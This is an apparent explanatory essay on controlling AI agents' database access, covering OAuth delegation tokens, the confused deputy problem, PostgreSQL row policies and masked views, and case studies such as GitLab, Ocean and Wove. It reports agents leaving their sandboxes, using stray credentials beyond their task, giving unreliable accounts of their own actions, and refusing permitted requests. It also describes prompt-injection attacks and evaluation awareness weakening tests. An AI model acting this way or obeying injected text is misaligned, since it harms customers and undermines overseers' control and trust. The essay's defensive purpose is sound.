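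Independent results are less reassuring than the developers' own. Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) describes a review of 100 agents in commercial use, in which only 11% resisted an attack from a single hostile document. That figure counts agents, while the developers' figures mostly count attacks, so the two aren't directly comparable. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security vendor PromptArmor, tests agents on long business tasks and reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider. An agent that resists every attack in one test may therefore still be vulnerable to the attacks in another. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

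Attackers can deceive engineers too, and people do give passwords to strangers who sound official. But an engineer who reads a delivery note telling her to export the customer table will think it odd and ignore it, while an agent may follow it. To deceive the engineer, an attacker would have to win her trust, and she might mention the approach to a colleague. An attacker targeting an agent can practice privately on the same model first. The agent's final answer may also look normal, giving its user no reason to be suspicious.

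Read-only access puts customers' privacy at risk whether an engineer or an agent has it, but a record that an agent reads can also affect what the agent does next. An agent that can see other customers' data and send information out, such as by email, can leak that data without permission to change the database.

### Speed and the GitLab deletion of 2017

Late in the evening of 31 January 2017, a GitLab engineer was trying to repair a copy of the company's production database that had fallen behind the original. He meant to empty the copy's data directory but ran the command on the machine that held the live database. According to GitLab's public notes and its later postmortem, he noticed within a second or two and stopped the command, but by then only about 4.5 GB of roughly 300 GB remained.

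GitLab's routine backups had been failing because of a mismatch between software versions, and the warning emails had not arrived. The company restored service from a snapshot about six hours old, which the same engineer happened to have taken for testing. It lost changes to roughly 5,000 projects, along with about 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts.

This closely resembles the PocketOS incident. In both cases, a person or an agent working on a less important system destroyed the live one in seconds, and backups that should have prevented harm failed to do so. A destructive command runs equally fast whether an agent or an engineer sends it, so the speed of a single action barely distinguishes the two.

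Agents can take many more actions than engineers in the same amount of time. A manager at GitLab who grants an engineer 12 hours of read access is probably thinking of what one person can do in a working day. At one record a minute, she could open 720 records. An agent making ten queries a second could make 432,000 queries. The gap in how much data each can reach is smaller than these figures suggest, because an engineer can copy the whole table with one query. But she has to decide to do so, whereas an agent can reach the same total through many small lookups, none of them unusual on its own.

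The volume of agents' work also strains the people who review it. Bytebase, which sells software for managing database changes, reports in an undated post that one agent platform at Uber produces 11% of the code changes Uber accepts. The payments company Stripe still requires a person to review every change an agent writes. Both examples concern code, which waits until somebody accepts it, whereas a command sent straight to a database takes effect at once.

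### Many copies of one model

Czapiński and Wolafka assumed in their formula for outages that engineers make mistakes independently, but copies of an agent that share a model and instructions don't. If 100 teams each have a 0.1% chance of a serious error and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one team has an outage is about 9.5%, and more than one outage at a time is very unlikely. If the errors are perfectly linked, the chance of an outage falls to 0.1%, but any outage would affect all 100 teams at once. The expected number of team failures is 0.1 in both cases.

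Copies of the same agent work on different data, so their mistakes are only partly linked. Still, a misleading column name or a note planted by an attacker that fools one copy is likely to fool others. A company could survive an outage on one team but not on a hundred at once, so it has reason to care about linked mistakes even though they don't raise the average number of outages.

Shared errors also weaken two-person approval, which protects data only if the two parties are unlikely to make the same mistake. When one copy of a model checks another, it may repeat the other's mistake. *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (Nadella, 2026) makes the related demand that no model be responsible for verifying its own work.

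Because copies of an agent are the same, a correction spreads as easily as an error. The engineer who ran the command behind GitLab's deletion probably remembers it, but the next person to join the team had to learn the lesson some other way. A company can give every copy of an agent a new restriction in an afternoon. The model's developer can also change every copy at once by releasing an update, and the new version may behave worse in some way that nobody at the company has tested.

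### Nothing to lose

An engineer who misuses customer data can lose her job, face a lawsuit or go to prison, but an agent can't. Bytebase extends this point to mistakes, writing that "no agent feels the weight" of typing a command that deletes a production table.

The threat of punishment deters people less than this suggests. *An Ugly Truth* (Frenkel and Kang, 2021) reports that Facebook dismissed 52 employees for abusing their access to user data between January 2014 and August 2015, and that count includes only those it caught. The Ring employee who spied on customers presumably also risked being fired. Fear of punishment does even less to prevent honest mistakes like that of GitLab's engineer, who believed he was on the right machine.

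Agents also have fewer personal motives to misuse data. None of the reported incidents involved an agent looking up a former partner, and the unwanted actions that Anthropic found were attempts to finish the user's task. The likelier risk is that an employee uses an agent to snoop. The employee still risks their career if the log ties the query to them.

When an agent acts in place of an engineer, the company loses someone who can answer for the decision. GitLab's engineer could explain which machine he thought he was using, and the company could check his account against the logs. An agent's explanation of its own actions is much less reliable, as the Replit case showed. An engineer who starts an agent can answer for having started it, but if the agent runs every night on a schedule, there may be nobody who looked at that session.

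### Where agents are easier to control

A company can test an agent hundreds of times on invented records before giving it access to real ones, but it could never put a new engineer through 43 staged temptations, let alone repeat them after every training course. However, models increasingly recognise tests. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses a measurement in which an investigator examined the model's internal activity and a judge scored each transcript. In 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, awareness of a test appeared to shape a real choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little idea of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A good test result is therefore still evidence, but weaker evidence than the number of trials suggests.

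Narrow rights are also easier to impose on agents than on engineers. Engineers who can't do their work complain, and companies give in and grant standing access. An agent has no status to defend and can receive a new set of rights for each task. But it may still get around a restriction, as Siren shows, so the company has to make sure that the agent can't get hold of any other credential.

An agent's activity can be logged more completely than an engineer's, because every request an agent makes passes through software that can record it. These records can later be searched for past incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error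 had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The search found the same four cases and no others as severe.

No employer could search everything its engineers do at work like that. But the search had gaps. An earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts missed the fourth case because it left out a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. The reviewer was also a Claude model checking Claude models, the arrangement Nadella warns against.

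Finally, a company can stop an agent in the middle of a task without holding a meeting or giving notice. This helps when the agent is running a long series of small queries. It would not have prevented the deletion at PocketOS, which took nine seconds. Stopping halfway through a change can also leave records in a worse state than finishing the change or never starting it.

### Which differences call for prior approval?

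Preventing an agent from using credentials outside its task depends mainly on access limits. A manager who carefully approves the task still has no control over a key the agent finds later. The remedy is to keep other keys out of the agent's reach and give each key very few permissions.

The number of actions agents take is also a reason for limits, such as a cap on rows per hour. A cap would be just as effective at restraining an engineer who copies a whole table. Prior approval or an enforced delay makes sense for irreversible deletions, but GitLab's case shows that this applies to people too.

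Prompt injection is the best reason to require extra approval for agents, but the approval has to come after the agent reads the data and before it takes any action that could do harm, such as sending data outside the company. When a manager approves a database session, the agent has not yet read the customer note that may contain an injected instruction. A company that removes the agent's means of sending anything out needs less approval, because an injected instruction can then do less harm.

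Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so one copy is a poor choice to approve another's access. For the same reason, it is better to start a new agent with one team before giving it to a hundred. Agents also have no career to lose. This matters mainly for the log, which should name a responsible person. It supports prior approval only for agents that run unattended, because without that approval nobody has taken responsibility for the session.

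### One gate, a powerful insider or separate rules

Bytebase argues that every database change should go through the same approval process, whoever wrote it, just as code changes already wait until someone accepts them. In Bytebase's product, an agent has its own identity and submits its change for automatic checks, which catch errors such as an update with no clause limiting which rows it affects. Sensitive changes then go to a person, and the log records both the agent and the human it acted for. Bytebase reasons that a company can't make an agent trustworthy by writing rules into its instructions, so it should check the change rather than worry about the author.

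Bytebase profits if companies accept its argument, but the argument is sound for the changes it covers. Its weakness is that the gate can't stop actions that bypass it. GitLab's engineer deleted files on a server and the PocketOS agent deleted a storage volume, both without sending a command to the database. The gate for changes also doesn't prevent harmful reads, which Bytebase treats as a separate problem.

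Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, proposes that companies treat models as insider risks because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised. He wants to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". The controls would sit outside the model, every meaningful action would leave a record that nobody can alter, and an authorised person could always stop a model mid-task. According to Neely (2026), in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, Nadella added in Sydney in November 2026 that each agent needs its own identity, permissions and audit trail, as an employee has. Neely compares this to a bank, where even a brilliant analyst doesn't get signing rights over the treasury account.

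Microsoft sells tools for this purpose, according to Business Insider's *Satya Nadella says AI agents should be treated like employees* (2026). Nadella's proposal is stricter than the comparison with employees implies, because he would assume from the start that a model is compromised, and few companies treat their own engineers that way. Given the injection rates, that assumption is reasonable for an agent that reads customers' text but excessive for one that reads only a payment's status code.

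Others hold that agents need rules of their own. Papapanagiotou and colleagues, for example, call for dry runs and automatic cut-offs. Many such rules would be good for engineers too. A dry run might have shown GitLab's engineer which machine he was on. The case for separate rules is strongest for measures that would make no sense for engineers, such as retesting an agent when its supplier releases a new version or cutting off its email access before it reads a delivery note.

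## Should an agent use its engineer's credentials or its own?

A company can set a separate review rule for agents only if its systems can distinguish an agent's request from an engineer's, which depends on the credential sent with the request. An agent can use the engineer's credentials, or many agents can share one service account. A third option is delegation, in which each agent or session has its own identity and acts for a named person, and the credential identifies both.

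| | Borrowed credentials | Shared service account | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name on the request | The engineer | The service account | The agent, acting for the engineer |
| What the company can revoke | The engineer's access, which stops her work too | The account, which stops everything that uses it | One session, one agent, or one engineer's use of agents |
| Can agents have their own review rule? | Not at the database | Only one rule for everything on the account | Yes, and it can vary by agent and by user |

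### Borrowed and shared credentials

Letting the agent borrow its engineer's credentials is easiest because nobody has to set anything up. It also has a safety advantage, since those credentials never give the agent more access than the engineer has.

The drawback is that nothing in the request shows that an agent sent it. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that an agent running in a user's local account can impersonate the user and act with all of her access. This undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove later who did something. If a thousand extra payment records are read during an engineer's session, the database log cannot show whether the engineer or the agent read them.

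When an agent uses its engineer's credentials, the database can't tell the two apart, so it can't enforce a rule such as "agents need approval before they change a record." The coding tool on the engineer's machine can ask for confirmation first, but she may be able to switch that off, as users of Amazon's Kiro can. A company that lets agents borrow credentials has in effect chosen the same review for agents and engineers.

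A shared service account at least separates agents from people. But it doesn't show which agent sent a request or which engineer wanted the data, and cancelling it stops every agent at once. If ordinary programs already depend on the account, a strict rule for agents would also delay jobs such as nightly invoicing.

In *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, Bradshaw (2026) imagines a rushed team giving a purchasing agent an existing service account with broad rights. Two weeks later, auditors find orders that broke the company's spending rules and suppliers whose bank details the agent had changed. The agent has no named sponsor, and investigators have to piece together what happened from chat records and tool logs. The case is easy to believe because every step saves the team some work.

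### How an agent gets a token in two names

Delegation needs a credential that names two parties. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define one way to issue it. Their specification, also known as RFC 8693, extends the OAuth standard and relies on an authorization server, a system that checks tokens and issues new ones. For the failed payment, the exchange would go like this:

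1. The engineer signs in and receives a token that identifies her. In the exchange this is the subject token, and it can include a field called "may_act" that names the agent allowed to act for her.
2. The agent's software has a token that identifies the agent. This is the actor token.
3. The software sends both tokens to the authorization server. It also names the system it wants to reach and the scope it wants, meaning the kinds of operation the new token should allow.
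4. The server checks both tokens and the company's policy. If everything is in order, it issues a new token with a short life, such as 30 minutes.
5. The software presents the new token with each request for payment data.

Inside, the new token might contain these fields, along with an expiry time:

```
{
  "sub": "engineer@example.com",
  "act": { "sub": "debugging-agent-17" },
  "aud": "payments-data",
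  "scope": "payments:read"
}
```

The outer "sub" (subject) field identifies the person whose authority the agent is using, and "act" (actor) identifies the agent making the request. "aud" (audience) is the system that should accept the token, and "scope" allows only reading payments.

If the software sends only the engineer's token, the server cannot record a delegation, so the new token has a "sub" but no "act". Jones and colleagues call this impersonation, because the agent is "indistinguishable" from the engineer to any system that receives the token. An impersonation token can still have a narrow scope and a short life, so it is safer than the engineer's password, but it can't support a separate rule for agents.

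With the "act" field, a company can let an engineer change a payment on her own authority but hold the same change for approval when an agent requests it. The system still has to identify "debugging-agent-17" as an agent, because an actor can also be a person, as in Jones and colleagues' example of an administrator acting for a user. McGuinness (2026) points out in the draft standard *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing specifications have no consistent way to classify actors by type. Until they do, a company needs its own register of agents or a naming rule.

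Many databases also have their own logins and can't read such tokens. A proxy or tool server in front of the database can read the token and apply the rule, as long as agents can't reach the database any other way.

Revoking the engineer's access also may not stop the agent immediately, because the exchange happens once and does not tie the new token to the two old ones. If the company suspends the engineer five minutes after the agent receives a 30-minute token, the agent could keep reading payments for another 25 minutes unless the company has built a way to pass the cancellation on. This is a good reason to keep tokens short-lived.

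### The overlap of two sets of rights

When a token names both an agent and its user, the safest rule is to let the agent do only what both are allowed to do. If *A* is the set of rights the company has given the agent and *U* is the user's set, the agent's effective rights are *A* ∩ *U*.

Suppose a support engineer asks the company's debugging agent why a customer's payment failed:

| Right | Support engineer | Debugging agent | Agent acting for her |
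|---|---|---|---|
| Read payment records | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read customers' contact details | Yes | No | No |
| Issue refunds | Yes | No | No |
| Read the application's error logs | No | Yes | No |

The agent can find that the payment is stuck halfway, but it cannot issue a refund. The support engineer can do that herself, under whatever review normally applies to her.

The row for error logs shows a drawback of the rule. The agent may need those logs to find out why the payment stuck, but the company doesn't let it read them for the support engineer. A developer who can read both payments and logs would get a better answer from the same agent. Letting the agent read the logs for everyone would fix this, but the logs often contain customers' details, and the agent's summary could reveal information the support engineer is not allowed to read.

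Token exchange makes this rule possible but doesn't require it. Jones and colleagues let each company's policy determine which rights a new token carries. The authorization server can apply the rule by granting only the scopes that both the engineer and the agent hold, or the system that receives the token can check that both are authorized.

The overlap is also only an upper limit, because it can still be broad if both sets of rights are broad. Restricting it to the rights that the task needs, *T*, gives *A* ∩ *U* ∩ *T*. Here *T* might be the right to read payments or, ideally, only one payment. Restricting access to one payment requires limits in the database itself.

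### The confused deputy

The overlap rule prevents a problem much older than agents. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, and could name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare had let it write to that directory, which also held the company's billing records. One user named the billing file as the file for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it.

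The user had no right to change the billing file, but the compiler had that right for an unrelated purpose. Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it acted for two parties and had no way to keep their authority separate. He adds that the code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong only when Tymshare gave the compiler the extra right.

An agent on a shared service account can fail in the same way. Suppose an intern who has no access to payments asks the debugging agent why a friend's payment failed. The agent looks up the record with the account's rights and tells him. The intern has now learned data the company meant to keep from him, without anyone stealing a password. Delegation with the overlap rule would block the request because the intern has no right to read payments. Borrowed credentials would also block it, since the agent would have only his access.

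Tymshare fixed this with a command that let a program "switch hats", stating whether it was using its own authority or its user's. A request to write to the billing file on the user's authority would then have failed. A delegation token does something similar by attaching the user's name to every request.

Hardy was not satisfied with this repair, because some programs soon needed more than two kinds of authority. He preferred capabilities, each of which is a single object that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The compiler would hold one for its statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output, so users could not direct the compiler to files they had no right to use. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capability systems and ordinary access control are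 fundamentally different. A token that covers one payment comes close to a capability, but a token for reading every payment is ordinary access control with a second name added.

Delegation does much less against prompt injection. Suppose the customer's note on the failed payment tells the agent to look up somebody else's payments. The overlap rule allows this because the engineer and the agent both have the right to read those payments, and the rule doesn't check whose instruction led to the request. It still limits the harm, because in the example above it would block a refund if the note demanded one.

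The software around the agent, rather than the model, should therefore choose the token for each request. If the model could choose between a narrow token and a broad one, an attacker's note could cause it to use the broad one.

### Objections to giving agents their own identities

The objection that a separate identity changes little if the agent's rights are still broad is largely correct. The token that the PocketOS agent found would have let it delete the database whatever name was on the token, and NIST acknowledges in its post that moving to modern authorization systems does not automatically fix overly broad access. A separate identity can even make an attack look normal. Enterprise Security Tech, reporting on guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies, describes how a compromised agent with excessive rights could approve payments while appearing legitimate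 in the logs. The guidance recommends both a distinct identity and tightly limited rights for every agent. A separate identity lets the company reduce the agent's rights without reducing the engineer's, but the company still has to make that reduction.

Access is harder to limit when agents start other agents. Token exchange can record the chain of agents by nesting "act" fields, with the current agent outermost. But Jones and colleagues require systems to base access decisions on the current actor and the token's main fields, and to treat earlier actors as information only. Suppose a debugging agent that can only read payments starts a repair agent that can change them. If the engineer can change them too, the overlap of her rights and the repair agent's includes changes, so the repair agent can make them even though the agent that started it could not.

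The authorization server can prevent this by never issuing a token broader than the one it receives. A read-only token can then produce only read-only tokens, however long the chain gets. This works inside one company but is harder across several. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the existing standard has no common rules for preserving or checking a chain over successive exchanges, and proposes six ways to do it. The white paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI* finds that current frameworks handle simple agent scenarios, but lists delegated authority for highly autonomous agents as a long-term open question.

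Security teams may also object that every new agent account is another target for thieves. A company with 300 agents would have 300 more credentials to protect, and some would remain after their projects ended. The overlap rule reduces this danger if agents have rights only when acting for someone. A thief with only the agent's token could then identify himself as the agent but couldn't read any data without an engineer's token as well. Using identities that expire after one session would reduce the danger further.

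An agent that runs at night is an exception, because no engineer is signed in. Jones and colleagues allow for a refresh token in such cases, which lets a program obtain new access after the user's original credential has expired. That brings back standing access, which is acceptable for a narrow job with a named owner, such as counting the day's failed payments, but not for a general debugging agent.

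The best-supported objection to a delegation system is that an agent can bypass it with one key left in a file. The PocketOS agent found such a key, and delegation would have made no difference as long as that key still worked. NIST warns in its post that an agent may find and use forgotten credentials even when its own authorization is strictly limited.

To make stolen tokens useless, the post recommends Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which ties a token to a secret key held by the rightful caller. The caller signs each request with that key, so a thief cannot use the token without it. NIST (2026) finalized guidelines on protecting tokens in September. But these methods don't protect an old key that works for anyone who has it, so the company also has to find and cancel such keys.

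The agent also has to run somewhere it cannot read the engineer's files. If it runs under her account on her laptop, it can probably find her credentials and use them instead of its own. It therefore needs a sandbox that contains no credentials except its own token, though agents sometimes escape sandboxes.

### What NIST has proposed

The NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposes a project at the agency's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds worked examples of security systems. The project would apply existing identity standards, including OAuth, to agents inside companies. It would link each agent to a specific user and each logged action to the agent that took it. Its initial scope excludes agents from untrusted outside sources. The planned result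 is a nonbinding practice guide based on commercially available products.

Much of the paper consists of questions, several of which a company adopting delegation has to answer for itself. Booth and colleagues ask whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for a task, how to issue and revoke its keys, and how to tie its identity to a person's for approvals. They also ask how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict which actions an agent will need. Another question, similar to the case of the error logs, is how a company can tell whether a user may see the result when an agent combines data from several sources.

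The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the outline of a November conference session. NIST's August post, which draws on the responses, calls for agents to be "first-class entities" with their own identifiers, credentials and rights, bound to the identity of whoever operates them. It says businesses and suppliers of identity systems agree on this. The second post in the series, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed in October.

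The project is still at an early stage. In mid-November 2026, its web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, listed its status as "Soliciting Comments". ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the page's new term for AI.) The centre had published a summary of the responses and was taking further comments on a rolling basis, but had not published a draft project description.

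Other groups are writing technical standards in the meantime. In *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*, Flanagan (2026) compares three proposals for authorizing agents. Two of them were developed independently but are both called AAuth. One AAuth would extend OAuth, and the other is an input to work at the OpenID Foundation, a separate standards body. A company can use token exchange now, but it should expect to change how it labels agents and records chains of agents once one of these proposals prevails.

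## How can database access be limited to one task?

A delegation token rarely limits an agent to one customer's payments, so a company also needs limits in the database itself or in a program between the database and the agent.

A company could instead tell the agent which records it may read and rely on it to comply. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (Fei and Yang, 2026) tested how well models follow such rules. Each model received a question, a user's role and a list of the columns and operations open to that role. It had to either write a query in SQL, the standard language for databases, or refuse. GPT-5 broke the rules in 2.6% of cases on the easiest of three question sets and 17.8% on the hardest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke them in 4.9% and 13.3% of cases, respectively.

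Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The count also includes fairly harmless failures, where a model used only permitted columns to answer a question it should have refused. These made up about two-thirds of the violations by the smaller GPT-5-mini on the middle question set. Even so, the model asked for columns that the role could not read in about 4.5% of its answers there.

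Fei and Yang then removed the forbidden columns from the database description given to each model. One version of DeepSeek requested forbidden columns half as often as before, but GPT-5-mini guessed their names and requested them twice as often. Fei and Yang conclude that the database should still enforce the limits, because it always treats the same query from the same role the same way.

### What each limit stops

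A database role is an account with its own set of rights, which a company can limit to reading certain columns. Row-level security limits each role to the rows that a policy allows. A view is a stored query that users can read like a table, and a masked view replaces sensitive values with partial or dummy ones.

| Limit | Stops changes to live data? | Stops reads of other customers' data? | Protects the live service from slow queries? |
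|---|---|---|---|
| Read rights on named columns | Yes | Only for the withheld columns | No |
| Row-level security | Only for the hidden rows | Yes | No |
| Masked view | No | Only for the masked values | No |
| Read replica | Yes | No | Mostly |
| Time limit on queries | No | No | Partly |
| Cap on rows returned | No | No, but slows bulk copying | Partly |
| Restricted request format | Yes, if it has no write operation | Only if it also limits rows and columns | Partly |
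| Anonymised copy | Yes | Mostly | Yes |

No single limit covers all three dangers, so a company has to combine several.

### A worked example in PostgreSQL

PostgreSQL is a widely used open-source database that can enforce most of these limits itself. Suppose customer 4127 complains that invoices keep failing, and an engineer gives the ticket to an agent. The agent needs the error codes, amounts and dates of that customer's failed invoices. The customer's email provider might also matter, but the full address doesn't. An administrator could set up the access like this:

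```sql
-- The agent signs in as invoice_agent_17.
-- Nobody can sign in as invoice_view_owner.
CREATE ROLE invoice_agent_17 LOGIN;
CREATE ROLE invoice_view_owner NOLOGIN;

-- Which customer each agent may look at, and until when
CREATE TABLE agent_tasks (
  agent       name PRIMARY KEY,
  customer_id bigint NOT NULL,
  expires_at  timestamptz NOT NULL
);
GRANT SELECT ON agent_tasks TO invoice_view_owner;

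-- Read rights on named columns
GRANT SELECT (id, customer_id, status, error_code,
              amount, created_at, customer_email)
  ON invoices TO invoice_view_owner;

-- Row policies: the live application keeps full access
CREATE POLICY app_all ON invoices TO billing_app USING (true);
CREATE POLICY one_task ON invoices FOR SELECT TO invoice_view_owner
  USING (status = 'failed' AND customer_id = (
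    SELECT t.customer_id FROM agent_tasks t
    WHERE t.agent = current_user
      AND t.expires_at > statement_timestamp()));
ALTER TABLE invoices ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

-- Masked view: the only thing the agent can read
CREATE VIEW failed_invoices AS
  SELECT id, error_code, amount, created_at,
         '***@' || split_part(customer_email, '@', 2) AS email
  FROM invoices;
ALTER VIEW failed_invoices OWNER TO invoice_view_owner;
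GRANT SELECT ON failed_invoices TO invoice_agent_17;

-- Defaults for the agent's sessions
ALTER ROLE invoice_agent_17 SET default_transaction_read_only = on;
ALTER ROLE invoice_agent_17 SET statement_timeout = '5s';

-- Added when someone approves the ticket
INSERT INTO agent_tasks
  VALUES ('invoice_agent_17', 4127, now() + interval '30 minutes');
```

The agent can now read the masked view:

```
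SELECT id, error_code, amount, email FROM failed_invoices;

  id  |   error_code   | amount |      email
------+----------------+--------+-----------------
 7301 | TAX_ID_MISSING |  84.00 | ***@example.com
 7344 | TAX_ID_MISSING | 129.50 | ***@example.com
(2 rows)
```

PostgreSQL refuses a query for another customer's email address:

```
SELECT customer_email FROM invoices WHERE customer_id = 5093;
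ERROR:  permission denied for table invoices
```

It also refuses an attempt to mark an invoice as paid:

```
BEGIN READ WRITE;
UPDATE invoices SET status = 'paid' WHERE id = 7301;
ERROR:  permission denied for table invoices
```

The agent has no rights on the invoices table. It can read the view because a view normally uses its owner's rights to reach the underlying table, according to PostgreSQL's *CREATE VIEW*. Rasheed's note to the database's developers, *pgsql*, describes another kind of view that uses the rights and row policies of whoever runs the query. That kind can't do the masking here, because the agent would need the right to read full email addresses.

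An administrator can easily give the view the wrong owner. According to PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies*, row policies normally don't apply to a table's owner and never apply to administrators with full rights. If the owner of the invoices table also owned the view, the agent could read every customer's invoices, failed or not, without an error. Turning on row-level security can also cause an outage. A role without a policy can't read any rows, so if the administrator forgot the policy for `billing_app`, the live application couldn't read any invoices.

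The row policy looks up the agent's customer in a table that the agent can't change. If the policy instead read the customer number from a session setting that the agent could change, the agent could enter another customer's number. The table entry expires after 30 minutes, and the view is then empty. If the agent queries the view for another customer's invoice, it gets an empty result rather than an error, so it could wrongly conclude that the invoice doesn't exist.

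Masked email addresses can still identify people. An address at a large email provider reveals little, but a sole trader's domain may contain her name. PostgreSQL's *Rules and Privileges* also warns that when a view filters rows by itself, a user can write a function that runs before the filter and prints every row, unless the view's creator sets the `security_barrier` option. The view in this example doesn't need the option because the row policy does the filtering. But a user may still be able to infer something about hidden data, such as roughly how much there is, from how long queries take.

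The view also leaves out any notes the customer typed. This keeps personal details away from the agent and removes one route for prompt injection. But the agent then can't find a fault caused by the notes, such as a character the invoicing program can't print.

### Why a read-only setting comes second

A transaction is a group of database commands that take effect together, and PostgreSQL can mark one as read-only. PostgreSQL's *SET TRANSACTION* lists the commands this blocks, including those that insert, update or delete records and those that create or drop tables. The example makes read-only the agent's default, but anyone who can send SQL can override that default, as the agent did with `BEGIN READ WRITE`.

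The update failed anyway because the agent's role had no right to change invoices, and the agent can't grant itself that right. If the administrator had relied on the read-only default and given the role rights to read and update invoices, with a row policy that allowed both, the same two lines would have marked the invoice as paid. The default is still worth setting because it catches accidental writes if somebody later gives the role too many rights.

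A flaw in one of Amazon's tools shows the danger of limiting an agent by anything weaker than withholding database rights. AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026), a security notice from September, concerns a tool server that connects agents to PostgreSQL. In read-only mode, the server checked incoming SQL against a list of forbidden inputs, but the list was incomplete. An attacker could hide crafted SQL in content that a legitimate user submitted, and the server might then change data. AWS fixed the list, but it calls a dedicated database role with only the necessary rights "the strongest control", because the database then enforces the limit whatever SQL it receives.

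AWS also advises against connecting such a server through an administrator's account, which bypasses row policies and can read stored credentials and end other users' sessions. A read-only transaction would not prevent these actions, because none of them changes a record in a table.

A read replica prevents writes more reliably than a read-only default setting. According to the PostgreSQL documentation, every transaction on a replica is read-only, and no user can change that. Slow queries also mostly load the replica instead of the live database. But the replica holds the same customer records as the original, so it needs the same column and row limits. It can also lag slightly behind, so an agent checking a repaired invoice may see the version from before the repair.

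An agent that sends its own SQL can switch off the time limit as easily as the read-only default. PostgreSQL's *Client Connection Defaults* explains that the limit also applies to each statement separately, so it stops one very slow query but not thousands of quick ones. PostgreSQL has no setting that caps how many rows a role may read. A company that wants a dependable time limit or a row cap therefore has to put a program between the agent and the database.

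### A read-only assistant and confidential reviews

Evil Martians, a software consultancy, built an assistant called Ocean into the application it uses to manage staff, projects and payments. Employees ask questions in plain language, and Ocean answers them by querying the database. Ocean could originally run any read-only SQL query. This seemed safe because much of the operational data was already open to everyone in the company, according to *Access control for AI agents on Rails* (Platonov and Turner, 2026).

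The company later moved its peer reviews into the same application, and the chief executive asked whether Ocean could reveal them. Nobody was sure, so the team tested it on demonstration data by asking for all active review assignments, including the written feedback and scores. Ocean returned them, along with the reviewers' names, which the request had not mentioned. The test involved no attacker or injected instruction, and it changed nothing in the database.

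Hardy's confused deputy explains the leak. The application hid reviews from people who shouldn't see them, but Ocean's queries ran with the application's own rights and bypassed those checks. Ocean also limited each query to 500 rows, which would have made little difference because a small company's reviews may well fit within that limit. The code had a five-second time limit, but the team had disabled it while waiting for a software fix.

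The team could not copy the PostgreSQL example because its database is SQLite, which has no user roles or row-level security. It also didn't want to duplicate in the database the access rules already in the application's code. This is a reasonable objection to the PostgreSQL approach, because two sets of rules can become inconsistent. But if the rules stay in the application, every route to the data has to go through it, and the original Ocean had a route that didn't.

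In the new design, each table has a declaration of which rows the current user may see through Ocean and which columns Ocean may show. Ocean can't read a table without a declaration, so a new table can't be exposed by accident. Ocean can still run free-form SQL on tables that are open to the whole company. For more sensitive tables, it has to use a narrower tool that accepts only simple filters and applies the declared limits. When the team repeated the test, Ocean returned two review assignments with no feedback or scores.

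The restrictions made Ocean slower and, at first, too cautious. One sample question that combined review assignments with project dates took six tool calls, where unrestricted SQL might have needed one. When a user asked for "all" reviews, Ocean refused instead of showing the ones that user was allowed to see. The team fixed this by changing Ocean's instructions, which didn't affect the access limits because those were in code.

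During tests, the team now plants a secret value in the database, and an ordinary program checks whether it appears in Ocean's answers. The test therefore doesn't rely on a model to identify leaks. Any company that gives an agent database access could run a similar test.

### Wove's request format

Wove's *How we let Claude debug our production FMS in minutes* describes a stricter design. Wove makes software for global trade, and its engineers use the coding agent Claude Code to investigate faults in customers' shipments. The agent never writes SQL. It sends a structured request to a small program that builds the SQL itself. In Wove's format, a request for failed invoices would look like this:

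```json
{
  "table": "invoices",
  "select": ["id", "error_code", "created_at"],
  "where": [{ "column": "status", "op": "=", "value": "failed" }],
  "limit": 10
}
```

The program checks every table and column name against the database's own list and rejects any that aren't on it. The format allows filters, sorting and combining tables, but not functions or nested queries. To get records from the past hour, the agent has to calculate the starting time and send it as a plain value. Each query returns at most 1,000 rows. The agent's token expires after 15 minutes, and the program logs each request's table, columns, filters, duration and number of rows. Wove also sets a time limit on queries, though its post gives the limit as 5 seconds in the code and 30 seconds in the text.

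The format has no way to change data, and Wove says it will never add one. To change data, an agent has to propose new code or write a script for a person to review. The program also starts every database transaction as read-only, which Wove calls the most important line in the design. Wove argues that PostgreSQL would then refuse a write even if the program had a bug.

That is true of most bugs, but not of one that let an attacker's text end the read-only transaction and start another. Wove doesn't mention whether the program's database account has write permission. If it does, removing that permission would prevent such a bug from changing data.

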